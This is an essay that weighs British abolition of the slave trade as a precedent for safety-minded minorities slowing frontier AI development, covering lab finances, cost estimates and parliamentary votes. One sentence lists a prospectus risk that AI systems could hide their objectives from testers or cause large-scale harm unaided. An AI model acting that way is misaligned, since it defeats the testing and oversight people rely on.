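# Can Committed Moral Minorities Override Commercial Incentives in AI Development?

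## The question and its background

In 1807 the British Parliament outlawed British participation in the Atlantic slave trade, the shipping of captive Africans to plantations in the Americas. British merchants led that trade, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar with slave labour. A small group of campaigners had formed a society to demand the law twenty years earlier. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape ranked Britain's sixty-year effort to suppress the trade as the most expensive international moral action in modern history.

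People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to cite this history as a precedent. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman did so in the last of the BBC's 2025 Reith Lectures. According to the Corporations and Society Initiative's *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, Bregman held up the fight against slavery as a model and said that a small group of citizens could start a mass movement over AI. In *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, the historian Goldman (2025) called the history behind the lectures flawed. The precedent's usefulness depends on whether a small, morally motivated group really did stop a profitable trade, and whether the companies that build the most capable AI resemble that trade closely enough for the same thing to happen again.

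### What counts as an override

A committed moral minority is a group, well short of a majority, that pursues a moral aim and will not trade it away for money or office. An ordinary lobby, by contrast, will usually settle for a subsidy or a seat in the cabinet. A commercial incentive is the profit, market share or investment that an actor gains by continuing a practice or loses by stopping it. The minority overrides the incentive when it changes a practice that was still profitable, at a real cost, and that would otherwise have continued. A claimed case therefore has to pass three tests:

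1. The practice was still profitable when it stopped.
2. Stopping it had a real cost.
3. It would not have stopped anyway.

Suppose forty fishing boats form a cooperative and earn a tenth of their income from catching sea turtles, and buyers are asking for more. Five owners think the killing is wrong and refuse to sign any joint contract until it ends. The cooperative stops catching turtles, and every boat earns less. In the next bay, where nobody objects, the catch goes on for decades. This case passes all three tests. Now suppose the regional government had already decided to close the turtle fishery that spring. Turtle fishing is still profitable and the boats lose the same income, but the case fails the third test because the catch would have ended without the five owners.

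Kaufmann and Pape apply a similar standard to states. They define a costly moral action as one that has an explicit moral justification and on balance damages the wealth, lives or security of the acting country's citizens, many or most of whom recognise the costs. They add that the policy's strongest supporters must bear some of the loss. They would call it a hijacking of the state if a small group pushed all of the loss onto other people. Their definition includes the first two tests but not the third.

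The third is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on what would have happened without the minority. Christopher Brown, a historian of the British Empire at Columbia University, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody can prove or disprove what would have become of slavery without the campaigners. Brown himself thinks abolition was very unlikely. A ban that follows a campaign is little evidence by itself that the campaign caused it. In *What does it take to ban a thing*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant drew lessons from what individual British abolitionists did. Another objected that public opinion might have been turning against slavery in any case, slowly changing politicians' incentives. A minority can also meet the test in part. If it ends a practice fifty years before economics would have, it has overridden the incentive for those fifty years.

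### The course of British abolition

Kaufmann and Pape describe how much Britain had to lose by ending the slave trade. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Both shares were rising. Britain's trade with the West Indies was worth more than all its other trade with the empire.

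Abolition ended British buying and shipping of slaves in 1807. Emancipation was a separate step, which freed the people already enslaved in most British colonies between 1833 and 1838.

- 1787: Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. As UK Parliament's *1807 abolition of the slave trade* explains, they saw the end of the trade as a first step towards the end of slavery itself.
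- 1789: William Wilberforce, the campaign's leader in the House of Commons, first moved for abolition there.
- 1807: Parliament passed the Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. An estimated 700,000 Africans remained in slavery in the British West Indies when it came into force, according to Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*.
- 1823: Abolitionists in Parliament resumed their campaign, this time for gradual emancipation.
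- 1833: The Slavery Abolition Act received royal assent on 28 August. It granted slave owners £20 million in compensation and the enslaved nothing.
- 1834: The Act took effect on 1 August. It freed children under six and bound everyone else to "apprenticeship", unpaid labour for their former owners for up to six years.
- 1838: Apprenticeship in the British West Indies ended early, on 1 August. Territories under the East India Company lay outside the Act.
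- 1867: Cuba, then a Spanish colony, began to enforce its ban on importing slaves, as Brazil had done in 1850. With that the Atlantic trade came to an end.

Kaufmann and Pape put the average cost to Britain over those sixty years at nearly 2 percent of national income a year.

### Frontier AI and the pressure to be first

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a computer program that its makers train on huge amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. The best models now write software and carry out research as well as answer questions. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names the heads of the four biggest laboratories: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Chinese developers are trying to catch up.

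Being first pays partly because customers can switch to a better model when one appears. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which would be a high rate in most industries. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) treats it as a slowdown and attributes it mostly to a period when rivals' models worked better in practice. Other causes, such as a seasonal dip in use, may have contributed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of falling behind. Still, it suggests that a few months of second-best models can slow a company's revenue growth.

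A lead in AI may also help a developer extend it. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its initial public offering that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. The developer with the best model therefore has the best tool for building the next one. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to reach something like this, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that believes this will expect to lose far more from a pause than the sales it misses in the meantime.

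Training a model requires compute, the specialised chips and the data centres that house them, and a developer has to pay for much of it before the model earns anything. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on delivering its services, chiefly on running its existing models, which left a gross profit of about $2.2 billion. Research and development, including training, cost $8.6 billion. Investors have to cover such a gap. According to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026), by December OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the whole year, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was still trying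 to close a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time.

The plans behind these numbers keep growing. OpenAI gave investors a compute figure of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anthropic's obligations are on a similar scale. In September, it had $518 billion of compute on order, most of which it could not cancel (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

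| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion | Dina; Mowshowitz |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | about $13.5 billion | $567 million | Dina |
| Planned or committed compute | $856 billion | roughly $800 billion | Stan; Mowshowitz |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (sought from investors) | $1.4 trillion (stock market) | Dina |

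The two companies depend on outside capital in different ways. OpenAI needs it to keep operating at its present rate. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held most of the money it had ever raised. It then raised more than $100 billion by going public in November. Anthropic depends on investors because of the compute it has promised to buy, and a company with bills of that size cannot easily stop releasing models that customers will pay for.

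These accounts complicate the first test. A British slave merchant in 1806 had a business with known returns, whereas OpenAI loses money every quarter. Its incentive to continue comes from the revenue it expects next year, about $105 billion or triple the current level, and from what investors will pay today for a stake in that growth. For frontier AI, "profitable" therefore has to include expected profit that people have already borrowed or raised money against.

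Competition of this sort may weaken safety work. The Financial Times interviewed more than twenty researchers, investors, academics and policy specialists in September 2026. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), several of them thought that rapid progress and rivalry between companies made safety measures more likely to suffer.

### What safety-focused actors fear, and who disagrees

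Safety-focused actors are the founders, staff, board members, campaigners, funders and officials who put reducing severe AI risk ahead of speed or profit. Anthropic's prospectus describes many of their fears. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the main ones: AI systems that cause large-scale harm without human intervention or hide their objectives from their testers; criminals who use models for cyberattacks or biological harm; and a concentration of wealth and power that could destabilise relations between countries. The company told prospective shareholders that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

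In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than stopping it. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and also undesirable, since it would forgo great benefits in medicine and poverty reduction and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Other safety-focused actors want a complete halt, so the sacrifice needed to override commercial incentives depends greatly on who is asking for it.

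Many people doubt the danger of AI, or at least its certainty. Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, compared people with ties to AI companies to people in 1858 who made excuses for a slave-owning uncle. The post, *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, provoked an argument on a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good by reasoning carefully about evidence. One reader, Jesse Gainsburg, answered that slavery was a real and tangible atrocity, while reasonable people can disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The objection has force because abolitionists could produce witnesses to the harm they opposed. The worst harm that safety-focused actors fear is still a forecast, which makes it harder to ask people to give up money to prevent it.

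Others accept some risk but think slowing down is more dangerous. When the heads of all four big laboratories endorsed a more measured pace in September 2026, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Berkowitz reports that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show their proposal to be a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies bend the rules that govern them to their own advantage. That charge matters for the second test because a legal speed limit that protected today's leaders from newcomers might increase their profits, and accepting it would then be no sacrifice.

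### How such a minority might prevail

Owning the company is the most direct way for a committed minority to override commercial incentives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. But control of one company does not bind its competitors. An owner acting alone can only practise unilateral restraint, which means stopping or slowing a profitable activity while rivals continue it. In October Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. That reading was at least partly wrong,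 because a month later the company delayed training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Employees who own no part of a company can still influence it because it needs them. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and claims that those companies then took much more interest in that practice. He is a chief executive with a reputation to promote, but the mechanism is plausible wherever skilled researchers are scarce. Elmore takes the opposite view, that people whose careers depend on a business learn to defend it.

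Committed minorities can also put pressure on AI companies through buyers and investors. Abolitionists boycotted goods made by slaves, and a business choosing between AI suppliers could likewise favour the more careful one. Investors also have a selfish reason to listen, since Anthropic warned them that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The remaining route is to change the law, as the British campaigners did in 1807. A law binds unwilling developers too, so a company that obeys it need not fear losing customers to a domestic rival that ignores it. Proposals range from Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI to Amodei's outline for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies and limits on the speed of development. But a national law does not bind foreign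 competitors. Parliament in 1807 had no power over French, Spanish or Portuguese slave ships, and Amodei conceded in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese competitors.

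## What abolition cost Britain

Abolition overrode commercial incentives only if the slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it in 1807. For about a century afterwards, British historians assumed that it was, and described abolition as a victory of conscience over self-interest. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued instead that Britain gave up slavery because the slave colonies were losing their economic value, which historians call the decline thesis. If it is right, the abolitionists helped to close a failing business, and their success is no precedent for stopping a profitable one.

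### The decline thesis and the reply to it

Williams's argument, as the historian Ryden (2003) explains in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, begins with the first planters in Barbados and Jamaica. They had the best soil, and the Navigation Acts kept the price of their sugar high by reserving colonial trade for British subjects. At the end of the Seven Years' War, Britain acquired Grenada, Dominica and several other islands, whose fresh soil added to the supply. The output of the British West Indies more than doubled between 1750 and 1775. The American Revolution cut the islands off from their usual source of food, and 15,000 enslaved people in Jamaica died of famine between 1780 and 1787. By the turn of the century, on this account, the colonies were growing more sugar than their protected market could absorb, while Britain was turning towards free trade. Williams concluded that "overproduction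 in 1807 demanded abolition", as quoted in an essay on the debate in The New York Review of Books.

*Econocide* (Drescher, 1977) replied that Britain had come close to committing economic suicide. Drescher used overseas trade statistics, as Williams had, but found growth where Williams had seen decline. Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies rose sharply from the early 1780s. According to Kaufmann and Pape, its share of all British overseas trade peaked at 21 percent between 1803 and 1807. World sugar output reached a record 310,000 tons in 1805, and the British West Indian crop was worth about 4 percent of Great Britain's national income. Britain therefore had large shares of two flourishing businesses, with 52 percent of the slave trade and 55 percent of the world's sugar. It also had room to expand, with rich, uncultivated land in Jamaica and in the newly acquired colonies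 of Trinidad and Demerara.

Most historians sided with Drescher, and by 1999 Kaufmann and Pape described the decline thesis as discredited. Ryden has tried to revive part of it with better price data. Williams and Drescher had both used London sugar prices, which rose in wartime because of higher freight and insurance costs and general inflation. Ryden collected the prices that merchants paid planters in Jamaica, mostly in Westmoreland parish, and corrected them for inflation. These fell by more than 40 percent between 1795 and 1807, so a planter had to sell about two-thirds more sugar to bring in the same real revenue.

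That is good evidence that many planters were in trouble, but weaker evidence that slavery had stopped paying Britain. Ryden measures the fall from a peak, since the revolution in Haiti had briefly pushed prices up in the 1790s. Part of the gap between Jamaican and London prices went to British shipowners and insurers, although in wartime much of it covered real dangers. Ryden accepts that British trade with the West Indies was at its highest in 1807. Banning the slave trade for British subjects alone would also have been a poor way for Parliament to cure a glut, because foreign planters could keep buying slaves and planting more cane.

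In the thirty-five years after abolition, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly 25 percent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. Britain's share of the world's sugar dropped from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850. Most of that drop came from the rivals' growth. If the British colonies had held their output steady while every other producer grew by 210 percent, their share would still have fallen to about 28 percent. The British colonies did not share in this growth because they could no longer import enslaved workers. Deaths outnumbered births on most Caribbean plantations, and between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by 10.8 percent in Jamaica and by 25.3 percent in the newer sugar colonies.

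The timing also supports Drescher's view that abolition caused the decline. According to The New York Review of Books, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until Parliament abolished slavery itself. The full economic effect of emancipation appeared only after 1838, when apprenticeship ended and free people would not accept the working conditions that had made sugar so profitable.

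Historians accept more of the other half of Williams's book, which argued that slavery helped to make Britain rich. Few dispute that slave plantations contributed significantly to Europe's growth, but many doubt that they supplied a major share of the capital for the Industrial Revolution. The economic historians David Eltis and Stanley Engerman estimated that West Indian sugar added £5.4 million of value in 1805, after subtracting the cost of materials and services, compared with £10.5 million for cotton textiles and £12.8 million for woollens (reproduced in Daunton 2023). Sugar was therefore one of several large industries, bigger than linen but only about 2 percent of the economy. That share is half of Kaufmann and Pape's figure, which measures the gross value of the crop. An article in Prospect objects that such sums leave out benefits that spread far beyond the businesses directly involved,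 and calls slavery's part in Britain's enrichment "almost literally, incalculable". If that is right, abolition may have cost Britain more than any estimate based on the sugar and slave trades alone.

### The 1.78 percent estimate, line by line

Kaufmann and Pape tried to estimate the total cost of abolition to Britain, excluding its colonies. They listed eight kinds of loss and expressed each as an average yearly share of national income from 1808 to 1867.

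| Source of loss | Percent of national income a year | Kind of loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppression effort: naval, legal and diplomatic | 0.05 | Public spending |
| Payment to slave owners | 0.09 | Public spending |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Forgone tax |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Forgone trade |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Forgone trade |
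| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Forgone trade |
| Carrying sugar by sea | 0.23 | Forgone trade |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 | Dearer goods |
| Total as printed | 1.78 | |

The table's eight lines add up to 1.95, not the stated total of 1.78. The difference, 0.17, equals the line for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left that line out of the total by mistake, or on purpose because it overlapped with the supplies to slave traders, but the table has no note explaining the omission. Its source line cites "Kaufmann and Pape 1999", which is the article itself, and the article's reference list contains no other work under that name. The discrepancy is too small to affect any argument that rests on "nearly 2 percent", but anyone who reuses the table has to choose between the two totals.

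Three of the table's lines can be checked against other figures. Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt in 1833 at £800 million, or about 225 percent of a year's national product, which implies a national product of about £356 million. The £20 million paid to slave owners was therefore 5.6 percent of one year's national product, or 0.09 percent a year over sixty years. Eltis estimates that suppression cost some £12 million between 1816 and 1865. That is roughly 0.07 percent a year if national product stays at its 1833 level, and less if it grows, so the table's 0.05 is plausible. The sugar line is also about right, because duties favouring British colonial sugar cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846, which is enough on its own to account for the 0.24.

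The two items of public spending come to 0.14 percent of national income a year, less than a tenth of either total. Even that overstates the loss to the country, because the payment to slave owners was a transfer from taxpayers, and many of the owners lived in Britain. Forgone trade makes up 1.49 points of the 1.95, or about three-quarters. Those four lines are projections of what British merchants, shippers and manufacturers would have earned if the slave trade and slavery had continued, so nobody can check them against payment records.

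Popular versions of the estimate often omit this distinction. The historian Lester traces one of them to a campaign for a memorial in Portsmouth to the West Africa Squadron, the naval force that hunted slave ships. The campaign's founder said that in the 1840s the squadron took half of the naval budget and 2 percent of the country's GDP. Lester points out that this assigns Kaufmann and Pape's whole total to the navy, although the item that includes the squadron is only 0.05 percent of GDP, one-fortieth of the claimed figure. By Eltis's count, at its peak in the mid-1840s the effort against the slave trade used about 15 percent of British warships in commission and nearly 10 percent of naval manpower.

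A second popular claim is that the navy spent more on stopping the slave trade than Britain had ever earned from it. The Sunday Times printed this in 2021 and a year later added a note that the consensus among historians was otherwise. Eltis found only that, in absolute terms, Britain spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as it had made in profits from the slave trade over an equally long period before 1807. Lester adds that the profits were a larger share of national income, which was smaller then, and that British slave traders had been making them for some 200 years, not just the forty-six in Eltis's comparison.

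Eltis's comparison also raises a doubt about the largest line in Kaufmann and Pape's table. If profits from the slave trade were only a little higher than spending on suppression, profits alone seem unlikely to explain a loss eleven times as large as the suppression line, even in a growing trade. Much of the 0.55 is probably the wages, ships and trade goods that went into each voyage, which had other uses.

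### If the ships and workers found other employment

The cost of giving up a trade is the difference between what its labour and capital earned there and what they could earn elsewhere. A merchant who loses a contract worth £1,000 and finds another worth £800 is only £200 poorer. Kaufmann and Pape's table leaves out what Britons earned instead, so taking it at face value means assuming that the sailors, ships, looms and credit of the slave economy stood idle for sixty years.

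The total falls quickly without that assumption. The table below keeps the other losses as they are and reduces only the forgone trade.

| Share of lost trade replaced | Total from all eight lines | Total without the West Africa line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Half | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| All | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Kaufmann and Pape compare the campaign's cost with modern foreign aid. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of their national product in aid that did not oblige the recipient to buy from the donor. Norway, the most generous, gave roughly 0.81 percent. The campaign cost Britain a much larger share than Norway's if British merchants replaced half of their lost trade, but a smaller share if they replaced more than about three-quarters. Britain's public spending on the campaign alone was 0.14 percent, below the average for modern donors.

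British businesses certainly replaced some of the trade they lost. Industrial Britain was growing fast, and a cotton spinner who lost a customer on the African coast could look for others. British businesses also went on supplying slavery abroad. According to the New York Review of Books essay, British capital, credit, insurance and manufactured goods helped to make the illegal foreign slave trade profitable after 1807. In Sheffield, a centre of metalworking, a trade directory of 1825 listed makers of plantation tools for the West Indies and for Brazil, which was still importing slaves. Sheffield Libraries, Archives and Information's *Sources for the Study of Sheffield and Slavery* (2021) records this directory and a letter of 1839 in which William Vickers said that Sheffield had stopped sending machetes, hoes and cane knives to the West Indies because manufacturers on the Continent now made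 them for less than half the price. Vickers was writing to the chairman of a meeting against the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain, so he had a reason to stress foreign competition. If his letter is accurate, though, Sheffield would have lost some of these exports even without abolition.

Where Britain replaced lost trade by supplying foreign slave traders, abolition cost less because it was less effective, which abolitionists would have counted as a failure.

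Other evidence suggests that the replacement was incomplete. Some abolitionists had promised that trade with Africa in other goods would grow once the slave trade ended, but Kaufmann and Pape find that it did not. British merchants also met popular hostility for years in Cuba and Brazil. Eltis thinks the true economic cost was high because demand for sugar, coffee and cotton was soaring, and slaves remained cheap on the African coast while their price kept rising in the Americas. With an open slave trade, British planters could have cultivated far more land, consumers would probably have paid less, and manufacturers could have sold more goods to Africa, Brazil and the West Indies. An estimate based on the trade of 1807 is therefore too high if displaced workers and ships found good employment, and too low if it underestimates how far slavery would have expanded.

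Kaufmann and Pape's figures seem to support a cost of roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of national income a year. Even the low end is a real and lasting cost, so abolition passes the second test for an override. National income also leaves out the main benefit, which went to the nearly 800,000 people freed by emancipation.

### Who paid, and whether they knew

The losses fell on most of British society. Taxpayers financed the navy and the payment to slave owners. In 1833 officials expected that payment to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years, when members of Parliament and popular agitators were already demanding tax relief. Consumers paid more for sugar and other tropical produce. Manufacturers, shippers, merchants and bankers who dealt with Africa or the West Indies lost business, and their employees suffered too. Farmers in India and Egypt gained because they competed with the slave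 colonies.

The Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England who formed the core of the abolitionist movement, also bore the costs of abolition. Many belonged to the urban middle class that made and sold goods for export. They gained political influence from the campaign but no material benefit large enough to offset their losses. Kaufmann and Pape therefore conclude that abolition was a genuine moral action and that the Dissenters were not using the state for their own material gain.

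The cost of abolition says little about Britons' willingness to bear it if they didn't notice it. The best-known evidence that they did is a petition that 769 Sheffield metalworkers sent to Parliament in 1789. They said they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade abolished anyway because it was inhuman. They had a stake in the trade because, as Hinde explains in *A fuller picture*, merchants bought Sheffield metalware, shipped it to West Africa and exchanged it for slaves. But the cutlers lost no money by signing the petition, and the surviving evidence doesn't show how much of their income came from Africa. The town's archivists say that direct links to the slave trade are hard to find. The petition is therefore better evidence of what the signers understood than of how much they gave up.

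Defenders of the slave trade formed local committees, gave evidence to parliamentary inquiries and wrote to newspapers to argue that the trade was vital to Britain's wealth, according to Discovering Bristol's *The case against Abolition*. In May 1806 Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and member of Parliament, organised a petition against a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign territories. UK Parliament's *Petition from Manufacturers and Merchants of Manchester against the Foreign Slave Trade* lists the firms that signed it, most of which were in the cotton business and one of which made "African Goods". The House of Lords received the petition on 13 May, and the bill passed ten days later.

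Manchester had also supported abolition. By Drescher's estimate, two-thirds of the town's eligible men signed its first petition against the slave trade in December 1787. Voters in Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, went further in 1806, when they replaced a member of Parliament famous for defending the West India interest with a candidate who favoured abolition. These towns had more to lose from abolition than almost anywhere else in Britain, yet many of their inhabitants supported the campaign or at least did not punish its supporters.

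Britons did not foresee how long the cost would last. Abolitionist leaders usually played down the price of each new step. In 1807 they and others expected rival nations to follow Britain's example quickly, which would have spared British planters most of their competitive loss. Parliament therefore probably voted for a smaller sacrifice than the country eventually made. By the 1840s, Britons knew that other nations had kept trading in slaves, and the public had learned from long debates over the sugar duties that sugar cost more to produce with free labour than with slave labour. The policy's survival in those years is stronger evidence of a willingness to pay than the vote of 1807.

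Eltis has remarked that Britain would have raised its national income more by stationing its African squadron off Texas to protect an illicit trade in slaves from Cuba to the American South. Britain plainly was not maximising its income, but this does not show that conscience moved Parliament. Drescher credits the mobilisation of the public. Williams pointed to the sugar planters' waning political influence as well as their falling profits, and the low prices that Ryden found in Jamaica could have weakened them as a lobby even while the trade as a whole enriched the country. Politicians might also have adopted abolition for the votes or respectability it brought them. Britain's trade figures for 1807 would look the same in all three cases, so historians have to look for the cause in the record of how the campaigners won their majorities.

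## How abolitionists won in Parliament, 1787 to 1838

Neither side in the fight over the slave trade had enough committed supporters to win a vote in Parliament. According to Kaufmann and Pape, William Wilberforce could count on about thirty MPs who opposed the trade out of religious conviction and whom opponents mocked as the "Saints". The West India interest (planters, merchants and shippers who profited from Caribbean slavery, and their political allies) had a hard core of twenty to thirty-six MPs between 1796 and 1807. The House of Commons had 558 members until 1801 and 658 afterwards, so uncommitted politicians decided the outcome.

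The historian Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, gives a higher figure for the slave owners' side, counting between 55 and 64 members with West Indian connections in the Parliament elected in 1790. But only 23 of them, a number within Kaufmann and Pape's range, were among the 74 members who voted against abolition in March 1796.

### Petitions and defeats, 1787 to 1805

The campaigners tried to win over the uncommitted MPs by showing them public opinion. Their London committee wrote to supporters in provincial towns, who organised petitions. Jones (1998), in *Popular abolitionism in national and regional politics, 1787-1838*, describes this as one of the first successful long-running campaigns of "pressure from without". In 1788 Parliament received 102 petitions with probably more than 60,000 signatures. The Commons still rejected abolition in April 1791, by 163 votes to 88. By the following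 spring the campaigners had sent 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. Contemporaries noted that more people had signed than had elected the Parliament.

Campaigners also asked households to give up sugar grown by slaves. The boycott gave women, who could not vote, a way to take part. It did the planters no visible harm, since the sugar trade boomed in the 1790s, but joining it took more commitment than signing a petition because families had to give something up every day.

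On 2 April 1792 Wilberforce moved for immediate abolition of the slave trade. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, amended the motion to say that the trade "ought gradually to be abolished", and the Commons passed it by 230 votes to 85. Dundas proposed to end the trade in 1800. When the Commons chose 1796 instead, he withdrew from the proceedings. The House of Lords then insisted on hearing its own witnesses, and the session ended before the Lords reached a decision.

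Historians still disagree about whether Dundas blocked abolition or saved the principle of it. Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, thought a motion for immediate abolition would have failed in the Commons, and Wilberforce saw no chance of getting any bill through the Lords. Mullen accepts that the vote set an important precedent. But within days Dundas was negotiating with the planters, and he later insisted that abolition needed the consent of the colonial assemblies, which slave owners controlled.

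The French Revolution then made the cause look dangerous. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had revolted in August 1791. In early 1793 France executed its king and declared war on Britain, and in 1794 it abolished slavery. British republicans supported abolition, although few abolitionists were republicans themselves, and a pamphlet of late 1792 accused even Wilberforce of revolutionary sympathies. The government arrested reformers and banned meetings of more than fifty people, and the mass petitions stopped.

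Wilberforce kept bringing abolition back to Parliament, and in 1805 it failed for the eleventh time in fifteen years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. In the table below, the final vote comes from the same source, the 1804 figures from Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*, and the rest from Mullen.

| Vote in the Commons | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
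| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1791 | Abolition | 88 | 163 | Lost |
| April 1792 | Gradual abolition | 230 | 85 | Stalled in the Lords |
| 1794 | Ban on supplying foreign colonies | 56 | 38 | Failed in the Lords |
| February 1795 | Abolition from 1796 | 61 | 78 | Adjourned |
| March 1796 | Abolition | 70 | 74 | Lost |
| June 1804 | Abolition | 69 | 36 | Postponed by the cabinet |
| February 1805 | Abolition | 70 | 77 | Lost |
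| February 1807 | Abolition | 283 | 16 | Became law |

Kaufmann and Pape list 1804 among the defeats in the Commons, but the Commons passed the bill that year. In the table's five votes on full abolition before 1807, support stayed between 61 and 88 votes. The largest petition campaign the country had seen put abolition on Parliament's agenda and kept it there, but it did not produce a reliable majority.

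The vote of March 1796 was the closest. Ten or twelve of Wilberforce's usual supporters were at the opera or on their country estates, while Dundas and the West India interest were better organised. Dundas's followers cast thirteen of the votes against the bill. Without those votes, the bill would have passed the Commons, although the Lords would probably have stopped it.

Dundas was by then secretary of state for war and had a military reason to delay abolition. Between 1795 and 1808 the army bought about 13,400 enslaved men to serve in its West India regiments, which made the government the largest single buyer of slaves. The abolitionists therefore faced a government that wanted the trade to supply its army, as well as the merchants who profited from it. From 1793 until the trade ended, British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans across the Atlantic.

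### A new ministry and the saintly logroll

William Pitt, the prime minister for most of these years, voted for abolition but never made it government policy. After he died in January 1806, a coalition took office with Lord Grenville as prime minister and Charles James Fox as its leading Whig. Fox had opposed half-measures since 1789, when he compared regulating the slave trade to "restriction of murder" (Stamatov 2014, *Beyond and against capitalism*). Abolition had also become safer to support. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so a British ban no longer looked like an imitation of France. The naval victory at Trafalgar in October 1805 had also made the empire more secure.

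The new ministers began with a partial ban that they could present as a war measure. It stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign territories and to colonies captured from the enemy, which Britain might have to return when peace came. The attorney general introduced the bill, while Wilberforce's group appeared to take little interest in it. The bill passed in May 1806 and cut off between two-thirds and three-quarters of the trade, according to Discovering Bristol.

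It is unclear how many people this tactic deceived. Kaufmann and Pape say that it fooled no one, while UK Parliament says that opponents grasped the bill's wider effects only at its third reading. The Manchester manufacturers who petitioned against the bill that month certainly understood what they stood to lose. When a critic in the Lords accused him of introducing abolition under false pretences, Grenville answered that he would be "glad indeed, not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

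Grenville himself introduced the full ban in the Lords in January 1807. The Lords had blocked earlier bills but approved this one by 100 votes to 34. Lord Howick presented it to the Commons on 23 February. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that merchants and planters now admitted the trade was unjust, leaving only questions of policy and fairness to its owners. He added that slave ships made up less than a fifty-second of the country's export tonnage, that the money invested in them would find other uses, and that planters would gain by treating their existing workers better. He declined to promise compensation. One opponent complained that Britain would pay heavily for a measure that would "profit others little or nothing". Members had therefore heard a warning that abolition would be costly, along with the government's assurance that it would not.

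Support for abolition had grown from 70 votes to 283 in two years. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this to a "saintly logroll", in which a party that adopted the Saints' cause gained legitimacy. The party could show that Parliament listened even to the majority of Britons, who had no part in choosing it. In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes, as when one backs the other's canal in return for support for its harbour. The Saints could not do this because they would accept nothing less than abolition and agreed on too little else to offer a block of votes in exchange.

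Abolition was also a relatively easy concession for the ruling class, because most of its effects fell overseas. Letting Catholics hold office would have angered the king, and conservatives expected a wider vote to lead to further demands. Kaufmann and Pape think a saintly logroll becomes more likely when rulers fear losing power, when the cause would improve their reputation, and when the moral minority could plausibly ally with more than one party.

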